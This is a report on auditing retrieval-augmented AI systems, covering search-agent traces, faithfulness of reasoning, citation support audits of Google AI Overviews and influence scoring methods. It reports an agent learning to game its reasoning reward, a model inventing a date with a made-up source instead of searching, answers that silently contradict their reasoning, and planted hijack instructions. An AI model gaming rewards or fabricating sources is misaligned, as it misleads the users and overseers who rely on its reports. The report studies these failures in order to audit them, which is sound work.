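| Self-RAG | Whether to search; marks for relevance, support and usefulness | Probability of each mark; search threshold | None |
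| Corrective RAG | Correct, Ambiguous or Incorrect | Score of each passage; two thresholds | None |
| Search agent | Each query, each document opened, when it stopped | No single score | Reasoning text before each step |

An interface could turn any of these numbers into a sentence. For Corrective RAG, the log shows only that every passage scored below a threshold, and the scores may have been wrong, so "We searched the web because our own documents did not cover your question" would claim too much.

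### If the router had chosen the web

Suppose the router in the invented case had chosen web search, and the system had answered, "A tenant has 28 days to appeal a rent increase [1]", citing a charity's page about another region. The trace would show the route, the query and the web pages the generator received. A caseworker who knows the office has its own rules index would have good reason to distrust the answer. But she could not tell from the trace that the route had caused the error, because the trace does not include the answer the other route would have produced.

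An auditor could test whether the route changed the answer by running the question again with the route fixed to the rules index and everything else unchanged. Since generation varies, the auditor should run each route several times. If the answer is almost always 30 days with the index and 28 with the web, the route made the difference. If it is 28 with both, the generator may be relying on memory, in which case a better router would not help.

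The web results might also have included the official text of the amendment. In that case, the rerun would still show that the index avoids the error, but the error would also come partly from the generator, which received the right rule but used the wrong page. The office could then fix either the router or the way the generator handles rules from other regions.

In a system like Corrective RAG, the web search might have started because the evaluator had rejected all five passages from the index. In that case, the retriever would have found the amendment and the evaluator would have discarded it. If the log keeps the rejected passages and their scores, an auditor can trace the error to the evaluator rather than the retriever.

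### What a search agent leaves behind

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Before each search, the agent writes a thought and then a query. The retriever returns 50 paragraphs, and the top 10 go into the agent's context. The agent can search up to four times, so a single answer can involve up to 200 returned paragraphs, 40 of which the agent receives. Most caseworkers would not read that much to check one sentence.

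Each query depends on everything in the context so far, so a passage can affect the answer without supplying any part of it. In a variant of the invented case, an agent's first search might return only the tenants' leaflet, which mentions "the 2025 amendment". The agent then searches for the amendment, finds it, and cites it. The answer doesn't cite the leaflet, but without it the agent might never have looked for the rule. A display that lists only the cited passages would omit the leaflet that led the agent to the amendment.

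Logs of this kind can show where a search went wrong. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) asked agents to find the earlier papers that had inspired a piece of research. About half of the right papers did not come up in any search during a run. Even of the right papers in the retriever's top 100, two types of agent kept only 57% and 48% in their own top results. In one case, the retriever ranked two of the right papers first and fifth, and both agents retrieved them in their first search, so the paper classes the case as a ranking failure. A reviewer who saw only the final list would have assumed that the search had missed both papers.

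Reviewers can detect some influences on an answer only by comparing logs from several runs. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) recorded agents' queries, the documents they opened and their answers, while keeping each question and its documents the same. Changing the order of the initial evidence affected the final answers more when agents had to search for and open documents than when they received all the evidence in full at the start. Even a complete log of one run would show the order the agent saw but not whether it affected the answer.

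### Whether the reasoning matches the searches

The reasoning text helps make sense of such a long trace only if it matches what the agent searched for, found and answered. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu et al., 2025) tested for this match in several agents, including Search-R1 and ReSearch. Both learned to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in this case correct final answers.

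In each trace, the researchers checked whether each query followed from the reasoning just before it, whether the reasoning after a search properly used the results, and whether the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the first two and a simple text match for the third. The tests used Natural Questions, a set of general questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions need two sources.

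| Agent and question set | Query fits the reasoning | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 94% | 69% | 81% |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 82% | 56% | 77% |
| ReSearch, Natural Questions | 87% | 71% | 88% |
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 81% | 59% | 91% |

The reasoning was thus a fairly good guide to why an agent ran a search, but a much weaker guide to how it used the results. In over 40% of the judged steps on HotpotQA, the agent ignored the retrieved text, contradicted it or made claims that the text did not support.

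Accuracy did not reveal how poorly one version of Search-R1 used its search results. This version, trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, answered 48.8% of Natural Questions correctly, against 48.0% for the standard version, but its reasoning made proper use of the results only 24% of the time. Xu and colleagues read its traces and found that it often issued a new query without discussing the results of the previous one.

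The scores depend on the scoring method. The text match counts a paraphrased answer as a failure. On the last comparison for Natural Questions, Search-R1 scored 81% with the text match and 58% with an entailment checker. The paper describes the checker as too strict for such short answers.

The same paper introduces VERITAS, a training method that adds some of these checks to the reward. Across seven question sets, the share of reasoning that made proper use of the results rose from 61% to 70%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The first gain is less impressive than it looks because the model that scored the reasoning also supplied the reward during training. When the researchers applied the new reward from the start, the reasoning score rose to 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%, and they concluded that the agent had learned to game the reward. An operator who advertises a high reasoning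 score should therefore disclose whether the agent was trained on that score.

Even a genuine high score would show only that the texts agree. An agent could know an answer from training, summarize the passages accurately, and give the same answer it would have given without them. As Khan and Bhuyan point out, an agent can also describe its search honestly and still cite the wrong passage, and whether reinforcement learning affects such citations is a separate question.

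### Whether the written steps affect the answer

Researchers have to change reasoning text to find out whether it contributes to an answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small models chains of facts about made-up words and asked the models to write down each step. In one test, they replaced the result of a step with a different one and let the model continue. In 88.2% of cases, Qwen3-4B's answer changed to the one the new step implied.

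A model might change its answer because it rereads the edited text, even if it would not normally have relied on that step. The researchers therefore ran a second test. They left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal signals at that step with signals from a run that had reached a different result. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for swaps at random positions, so by this stricter measure about three-quarters of the written steps affected the answer.

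That is good evidence that reasoning text can contribute to the answer, but the test conditions made this more likely. The facts were made up, so the model could not have learned them in training and had to work through them, whereas a model might already know a common appeal deadline. The result also varied with the model. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure fell from 68% for two-step problems to 30% for six-step ones.

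Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, used a different test and found more problems. They gave 12 open models 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, and started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. To pass, a model had to change its reasoning or its answer as a result, stay coherent throughout, and explain any change of position. The models failed 49.7% of the time. Many failures were silent corrections, in which the reasoning supported one answer and the model gave another without explanation.

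The flawed arguments came from another model, and the models' reasoning was inconsistent much less often without them, so these results do not mean that half of all reasoning text is misleading. A silent correction may give the reviewer the right answer, but it also means that a mistake in the reasoning does not reliably indicate a mistake in the answer, and that even sound reasoning may not have produced the correct answer it accompanies. Models passed 70% of the legal problems but only 28% of the mathematical ones, a difference that Han and colleagues attribute partly to legal questions allowing more than one defensible line of argument.

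Neither study tested search agents, so their percentages do not carry over to an agent's trace.

### Checking the account against the log

Reasoning text is still useful to a reviewer, especially for understanding the purpose of a query. In an example from *AgentIR* (2026), an agent searched for music made in a "backroom studio", and a conventional retriever treated this as a search for video game studios. The reasoning showed that the agent was looking for a composer. *AgentIR* proposes giving the retriever the reasoning along with the query. In such a system, the reasoning is part of the search input, so the software certainly used it to select documents.

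A caseworker can use reasoning text in a similar way. If an agent writes that the tenant wants to know how much notice a landlord must give, the caseworker can see at once that the agent has misunderstood the question. She does not need to know whether that sentence caused the later steps, because she can compare it with the query the software sent.

The software logs each query sent and each document returned or opened as it happens. The model writes its account of these steps the same way it writes the answer, so the account can be wrong in the same ways. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, when asked about a date, argued itself out of using its search tool and listed possible dates from memory while admitting that it was unsure. It then gave an invented date with a made-up source. A reviewer who read only the answer might have trusted the source, but one who checked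 the log would have seen immediately that the model had not searched.

In another case from the same report, the search succeeded and the reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the final answer contradicted that conclusion. A list of searches would have looked normal, but the reasoning text revealed the error.

The table shows how a reviewer might check some invented statements from an agent's reasoning in the housing case.

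| What the model writes | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| "I searched the rules index." | The recorded query and route |
| "I read the whole 2025 amendment." | The exact text that the software passed to the model |
| "P1 is no longer in force." | The document's status in the office's records |
| "I took the deadline from P2, not from the leaflet." | Nothing in the log |

P2 and the leaflet both give 30 days, and the software passed both to the model. To test the last statement, someone would have to change or remove one of them and run the question again.

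## Checks of answers against their cited sources

Checking whether P2 supports "30 days" requires only the answer and the passage, so researchers can run support checks on products they do not control. In 2026, two university teams ran such checks on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results.

### How a support check works

A support check has three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense on its own.
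2. Fetch the text of the passages cited for each claim.
3. Judge whether the passages support the claim.

A person can do the judging, but large audits usually rely on an entailment checker, which takes a passage and a claim and returns a label such as "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed". Some checkers are small models trained only for this task, and others are general language models given written instructions. *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, uses a general model. For one score, the model labels only whether the passage fully supports the claim. For another, it can also choose partial support.

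Researchers usually test a checker against people's judgments, but people do not always agree with each other. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool for auditing legal answers. Two annotators with legal training sorted 148 claims into supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited, and they agreed on 131 (88.5%). The paper concludes that the tool is reliable at flagging claims but that its choice of label is only advisory. A caseworker could use such a tool to decide which claims to read first, but she would have to work out what was wrong with them herself.

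### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall and citation precision summarise the results. Recall is the share of claims supported by their cited passages, and a claim with no citation counts as unsupported. Precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they are attached to. ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), calculates both automatically. As *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) explains, ALCE applies them to whole sentences, but many later audits split sentences into smaller claims.

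Suppose the invented housing system gives a longer answer, with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Citations | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant has 30 days to appeal a rent increase | [2], [4] | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The limit used to be 21 days | [1] | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The tenant must use the office's appeal form | [3] | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The landlord cannot collect the increase during an appeal | [5] | No | 0 of 1 |

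Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%. If the system deleted the citation to P5, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 75% because the last claim would still have no support.

A real product can score very differently on the two measures. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) used human judges to assess four search engines. For one of them, YouChat, 63.6% of citations were good but only 11.1% of statements had full support.

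### How the method changes the score

Recall depends on how the checker splits the answer. If it divided the first housing claim in two (a tenant can appeal a rent increase; the limit is 30 days), recall would rise from 3/4 to 4/5. If it treated the last two claims as one sentence, that sentence would fail and recall would drop to 2/3. Scoring the answer as a whole would give zero. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that sources supported 69.4% of the statements made by GPT-4 with retrieval, but only 54.3% of its responses had support for every statement.

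Long sentences can also lower precision unfairly. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives an example in which one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims. ALCE's method marks the second citation as redundant, although a reader might find it useful.

Partial support is a matter of judgement. P1 gives a limit of 21 days, but its text might not mention that a later rule replaced that limit. A strict judge who saw only that text would reject "The limit used to be 21 days", which would cut recall to 50% and precision to 60%. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs under two definitions of precision. In one setting, GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the paper's own.

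The checker also makes mistakes. ALCE's automatic judgements matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. People disagreed with about a third of its decisions to mark a citation as irrelevant, which the paper attributes to the checker's inability to recognise partial support.

A checker's errors may not cancel out. Suppose sources support 80 of 100 claims, and a checker passes 85% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones. It will pass 68 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, so the measured support rate will be 70% instead of 80%.

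### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports an audit by a team at Washington University in St. Louis. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, the team ran 55,393 trending searches from servers in Northern Virginia, and Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page the Overview cited, producing 98,020 verdicts.

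| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the headline figure of 11% of claims that were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The university's summary (WashU, 2026) reports that 4% of claims contradicted their source, including the 1.4% for which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

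The check compared each claim with all the cited pages together, so a claim passed even if the page that supported it was cited for something else. The 89% pass rate therefore does not measure how often links led to the right page.

Xu and colleagues tested both stages of their method against human annotators. In a sample of 100 Overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed another 273 facts, about one in six. They also checked 20 verdicts of each type and agreed with 98 of the 100. Both mistaken verdicts overstated the support. This is a good result for the failure labels, but a sample of 20 "clear" verdicts, one of them wrong, is weak evidence about a label that covers almost 83,000 claims.

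The researchers treat 11% as an upper limit because some of the missing support may have been on pages they could not read. They excluded social media and video sites. Even if every contradicted or omitted claim in an Overview that cited such a site was supported, the failure rate would still be about 5.3%. Pages also changed between the search and the check. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly because weather forecasts had been updated. But the facts the model missed and the verdicts that were too generous could hide further failures, so the true rate may not lie between 5% and 11%.

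A reader sees all the claims in an Overview together. An average Overview contained about 13 claims, and only 41.9% of Overviews had support for every claim. The credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the claims matched them, so a link to a reputable site is not a good reason to skip the check.

### Right answers with the wrong location

A correct citation to a 40-page document may still leave the reviewer with a long search. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports an answer. They asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. Each model received page images, wrote an answer, and gave the coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence.

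To decide which evidence was essential, the researchers hid one element at a time and checked whether a model could still answer. They then scored the tested models as follows:

- A judge model rated the answer from 0 to 5, and separately rated how well the boxed evidence supported it.
- Software compared the boxes with the reference boxes. Two boxes matched if the area they shared was at least half of the total area they covered.
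- A question counted as a success if the answer scored at least 4 and the citation passed either test: a support rating of at least 4, or matches for at least 60% of the essential evidence.

| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Questions with a good answer and citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

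GPT-5.4 gave the best answers of any model, with an average rating of 87.1, but it succeeded on 59% of questions when the citation counted too. Because one figure is an average rating and the other a share of questions, the 28-point gap between them is not the share of questions with a good answer and a bad citation. The comparison between models is easier to interpret. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus gave answers of almost the same quality, but Gemini succeeded on more than four times as many questions as Qwen when the citation counted.

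In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked for the hourly rates in a contract's optional extension years. It gave all the rates correctly but cited the wrong table, which listed $145 where the answer had $170. A reviewer who followed that citation might well have rejected a correct answer.

Ma and colleagues found that imprecise box edges accounted for 1% to 5% of failures, depending on the model, while citing the wrong page or element accounted for 35% to 52%. Image quality matters more than box precision. Halving the number of pixels cut the score of Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model, from 22.5% to 11.8%. Many of the open models received reduced images because they could not process full-size pages, so the ranking partly reflects differences in image size.

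On a sample of 200, the judge model's average ratings were within 0.16 points of those from human experts. But the pass mark applies to individual answers, and two judges can disagree about those even when their averages match.

Ma and colleagues call their subject faithful attribution, but in this report's terms they measured support and location. They hid evidence to see what one model needed in order to answer, which does not show what evidence the tested models had used.

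### A medical audit

The other audit of AI Overviews, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), looked at health. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They got 3,481 Overviews, nearly all of them usable, with 24,060 statements.

Only about half of the statements could be checked against their cited sources. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose sources could not all be read. An entailment checker called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

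The researchers also judged 100 statements by hand and found that HallOumi was too strict. People found support for 67 of them. HallOumi passed 51 of those 67, along with 3 of the other 33. If *s* is the true share of supported statements, the checker's result should be

0.471 = (51/67) × s + (3/33) × (1 − s)

which gives *s* = 0.567, the corrected figure of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the margin of error is wide, from 45% to 69%.

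Both the corrected and uncorrected figures leave out factual statements that have no citations. Counting those statements as failures, as citation recall does, would lower the uncorrected result from 47% to 33%.

### Legal audits

The best-known legal audit is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; journal version 2025). Its researchers wrote more than 200 legal queries, ran them on commercial research tools and on GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

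Those products have probably changed since, but lawyers still file citations that nobody has checked. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also describes a case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Automatic checking can help, but its false warnings create extra work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same totals, about 41% of its warnings were right and the rest flagged correct citations.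 *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind in which the detector that found the most errors also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) suggests why legal checks are difficult. Verma altered real citations by replacing either the case or only the page number within the right case. Across fourteen model configurations, the models caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. When told to check the cited page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Verma concludes that models mistake a match in topic for support. A housing checker with the same weakness might pass "30 days [3]" because source 3, the appeal form, is about appeals, even though it gives no deadline.

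### Why the rates do not form a trend

Discussions of whether citations are improving often refer to two earlier tests. The 2023 study of search engines found that, averaged across the four products, 74.5% of citations supported their statements and 51.5% of statements had full support. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a source, not whether a source supported a claim (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). It gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools often guessed instead of declining to answer, and some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites.

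The other results also measure different things.

| Test | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four search engines, 2023 | The cited pages fully support the statement | 51.5% of statements |
| Commercial legal tools, 2024 | No false information and no false claim of support | 67% to 83% of answers |
| AI Overviews, spring 2026 | The pages cited anywhere in the Overview support the claim | 89.0% of claims |
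| Best model on CiteVQA, 2026 | Good answer and good evidence location | 76.0% of questions |
| AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | A page cited for the statement supports it | 47.1% of statements, or 56.7% corrected |

The support rates for search products may not show a real trend. In date order, they rise from about half to 89% and then fall sharply within six months. But that fall is between two audits of the same Google product, and the earlier audit had a separate health category, in which 94.8% of claims passed.

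Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of their questions may account for part of the difference. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, with only 74 Overviews about health, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words. But support in the medical audit fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Much of the rest probably comes from the method, because the medical audit used a stricter checker and compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, not with every page in the Overview. The questions still matter, since Agnoli and colleagues note that Oumi, the developer of HallOumi, found 67% support when it ran the same checker on a different set of Overviews.

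To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask successive versions of a product the same questions without changing the splitting method, the checker or the pass mark. The housing office could do this with a few dozen saved questions each time it changed its generator.

### What a supported claim establishes

A support check compares only the answer and its cited source. P2 therefore supports "30 days" even if the generator wrote the number from memory, and an entailment checker cannot detect whether it did.

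A supported claim can also rest on the wrong kind of source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim needs a source with the authority to establish it, given the jurisdiction, date and status of the document. The leaflet and the amendment both support "30 days", but only the amendment is law. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a similar point about health, where a real source can support a claim but be unsuitable for the patient or the decision.

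In the medical audit, a model graded the Overviews against the physicians' criteria. The Overviews' scores for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with the share of statements their sources supported, and Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that Google's model answers largely from memory or looks for citations after writing the answer, but their data can't distinguish between them. The checker's mistakes would also weaken any correlation, so a modest link may exist. The researchers did find a very weak correlation on shorter questions.

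The audit also found that 89% of the accuracy points the Overviews lost were for missing content and 11% were for stated errors. A support check can't find missing content, because it starts from the claims in the answer. If tenants in subsidised housing had 60 days to appeal, the housing answer could omit that exception and still have support for every claim. One of those tenants might then think on day 31 that it was too late to appeal.

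## Calculations that remove passages to measure their influence

An auditor cannot tell from a support check whether the generator took "30 days" from P2 or from the leaflet, P4. Removing passages can help the auditor find out, and researchers have used this idea to compute influence scores, which estimate how much each passage changed the model's output.

### Keeping the answer and changing the context

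Many methods keep the original answer and calculate how its probability changes when passages are removed. They do this instead of running the question again without P2 because the generator might word the new answer differently by chance, or write "30 days" again even though that answer had become much less probable.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score an existing answer, the software gives the model the question, the remaining passages and the original answer, then records each answer token's probability given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Because the model doesn't generate any text, each set of passages takes only one pass through the model, or one call.

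A long answer has a small probability even when each of its tokens is very likely. If each of 40 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.13. Researchers usually avoid very small numbers by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities.

*ContextCite* also lets a user choose one statement, so that the calculation covers only "30 days", given the preceding words "A tenant has". This suits the caseworker better because she doesn't care whether the generator would have written "Tenants have" instead without P2. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues aim for the same precision in *TokenShapley*, which scores single items such as numbers, years and names.

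Keeping the answer fixed can also hide some of a passage's influence. If the housing answer gave the deadline twice, the second "30" would still be probable without P2, because the model could copy it from the first.

### From removals to scores

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The software calculates the probability of the answer with all the passages, then removes one passage and calculates it again. The first probability minus the second is that passage's score, which measures its effect when all the others are present. The software then puts the passage back and removes the next one. With *n* passages, this takes *n* + 1 calculations.

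ContextCite removes many passages at once, and it usually works with sentences instead of whole passages:

1. Choose a random set of sources to keep. Each source has an even chance of staying.
2. Calculate the probability *p* of the answer with that set, and convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the logit.
3. Repeat, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

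The conversion in step 2 is needed because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fit uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that a model often relies on only a few sources for a given piece of text, so LASSO can find them with fewer calls than there are sources. In one example, ContextCite used 32 calls for a context of 98 sentences.

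The third method comes from game theory. Shapley values divide the result of a joint effort among the people who took part, and here the participants are passages. Imagine adding the passages one at a time in a random order and noting how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write it as

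φ(j) = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here *v(S)* is the value of the answer with the set of passages *S*, and the sum covers every set that leaves out passage *j*. The exact calculation needs a call for every possible set, including the empty one.

| Method | Calls for *n* sources | 5 passages | 10 passages | 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 6 | 11 | 99 |
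| ContextCite | Chosen by the operator, here 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,024 | About 3 × 10²⁹ |

For a context of five passages, ContextCite with 32 calls saves no calls over the exact Shapley calculation. It was built for long contexts, which its tests split into sentences. In tests with two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, its scores matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation, even with 32 calls. The tests measured how far the answer's probability fell when the highest-scoring sources were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources.

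### What the scores mean for the amendment and the leaflet

Suppose an auditor keeps P1, P3 and P5 in the context throughout and removes only the two passages that give 30 days. The probabilities are invented.

| Passages present besides P1, P3 and P5 | Probability of "30 days" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| P2 only | 0.60 |
| P4 only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Leave-one-out gives P2 a score of 0.70 − 0.60, or 0.10, and gives P4 the same. The Shapley value averages the rise in probability over the two orders in which P2 and P4 can be added. Adding P2 first raises the probability by 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60. Adding P2 after P4 raises it by only 0.10. P2's Shapley value is therefore 0.30, and P4's is the same.

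The leave-one-out score suits an auditor who wants to know what would happen if the office withdrew one document. "30 days" would still have a probability of 0.60 without the leaflet, so withdrawing the leaflet would matter little to this answer. An auditor who wants to divide the two passages' combined effect between them can use their Shapley values, which add up to 0.60, the full rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.70.

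The answer becomes improbable once P2 and P4 are both removed, so a caseworker who saw only "0.10" beside the amendment might wrongly conclude that the answer had little to do with it. Leave-one-out scores do not include the effect of removing both passages together, which she would need to learn whether the answer depended on the documents at all. A Shapley value of 0.30, like a retrieval score, is not the chance that the answer is right.

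Shapley values are also limited, because an auditor who sees only them cannot tell whether two passages repeat each other or are useful only together. In a variant of the case, P2 refers the reader to a schedule of deadlines, and P4 reproduces the schedule without explaining which line applies to rent. Either passage alone leaves the probability of "30 days" at 0.10, and the two together raise it to 0.70. Leave-one-out now gives each passage 0.60, but the Shapley values are still 0.30 each, the same as when the passages repeated each other.

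ContextCite's linear model has a similar problem. If it used all four rows of the table above and no penalty, each passage would get a weight of 1.52 on the logit scale. The fitted model would predict probabilities of 0.16 with neither passage, 0.47 with one and 0.80 with both, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent a second passage that adds little to the first. *AttriBoT* (2024), a study of ways to calculate leave-one-out scores with less computation, describes ContextCite as an approximation of leave-one-out. That description doesn't fit here, because leave-one-out gives 0.44 on the logit scale, while the weight of 1.52 equals the Shapley value on that scale. Reviewers should not compare scores from different tools, since the same passage in the same case can score 0.30 or 1.52.

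Scores can also be negative. If the probability of "30 days" rose from 0.70 to 0.85 when the auditor removed P1, the superseded rule, P1 would have a leave-one-out score of −0.15. An interface that hides negative scores would conceal this passage, which the caseworker ought to read because it conflicts with the answer.

ContextCite also combined influence with a support check. It gave a small model only the sources that had most influenced an answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The small model's replies predicted which answers were right much better than they did when it received the whole context. In another test, with planted instructions meant to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An auditor could use such a ranking to find a sentence that someone had hidden in a leaflet.

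### RAG-E and the gap between retriever and generator

The retriever ranks passages by how relevant they seem, while an influence score measures how much each passage affected the generator's answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) presents RAG-E, a tool that explains both the retriever and the generator and measures how far they agree.

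For the retriever, RAG-E uses integrated gradients, a method that divides a retrieval score among the words of a passage. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. A word can't change slightly, but the vector that represents it can. RAG-E therefore starts from a blank version of the passage, in which a marker for an unknown word replaces every ordinary word, and moves to the real passage in 100 small steps. For each word, it averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the result by the total change in the word's vector:

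score of a word = (real vector − blank vector) × average gradient along the path

The word scores add up almost exactly to the difference between the retrieval scores of the real passage and the blank one. If P2 scored 0.80 and its blank version 0.20, the word scores would total about 0.60, of which "appeal" might receive 0.25 and "rent" 0.20.

The choice of blank affects the result. Randl and colleagues compared blanks by hiding words in order of their scores and checking whether hiding high-scoring words changed the retrieval score sooner than hiding low-scoring ones. Random word scores get 0 on this measure. The unknown-word marker got 0.50 for the retriever DRAGON and 0.73 for the retriever Arctic Embed 2. The marker for empty space, which the original method recommended, got 0.41 and 0.67.

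The word scores suggested that both retrievers match keywords more than their designs imply, though the evidence is much stronger for DRAGON. On questions about Wikipedia subjects, 99% of the query's words were among the higher-scoring half of the document's words for DRAGON, compared with 30% for Arctic Embed 2. Nouns and names made up over 70% of the most influential words for Arctic Embed 2, which fits keyword matching but would also be expected if the system matched topics.

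For the generator, RAG-E estimates Shapley values for each passage and each token of the answer. Exact values for ten passages would need 1,024 calls to the generator, one for each subset of passages, so RAG-E makes only 100. It chooses the subsets in complementary pairs, so if one call keeps only P1 and P2, the paired call keeps the other eight. It then draws 200 random samples from the stored results, which requires no further calls. It fits a linear model to each sample, weighted so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, and averages the coefficients.

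With five passages, Randl and colleagues could compute the exact values, and averaging over many samples came closer to them than a single fit did. Averaging did not improve results on their test of whether the scores identified the passages that mattered. With 20 calls, RAG-E's averaged and single fits both scored 0.71. ContextCite scored 0.38, and MIRAGE, which uses signals inside the model, scored 0.25. The comparison favours RAG-E because the test scored each output token separately, while the researchers ran ContextCite and MIRAGE on the whole answer, which gave every token the same scores.

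### How often the generator passed over the top result

Randl and colleagues then gave three generators the ten highest-ranked passages for each question, in rank order. They used 200 questions from PopQA (single facts about Wikipedia subjects), 100 from QAMPARI (questions with several answers) and 100 from TREC CAsT (conversational questions). The table shows how often the retriever's top-ranked passage was not among the three that most influenced the answer.

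| Questions | Retriever | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | DRAGON | 77.5% | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| PopQA | Arctic Embed 2 | 76.5% | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| TREC CAsT | DRAGON | 40.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| TREC CAsT | Arctic Embed 2 | 34.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| QAMPARI | DRAGON | 23.0% | 16.0% | 41.0% |
| QAMPARI | Arctic Embed 2 | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |

The figures range from 16.0% to 77.5%, and the generator and the questions account for far more of this variation than the retriever does. The gaps appeared even though the generators' instructions stated that the passages were in order of relevance. A reviewer should therefore not assume that the answer came from the first passage in a trace.

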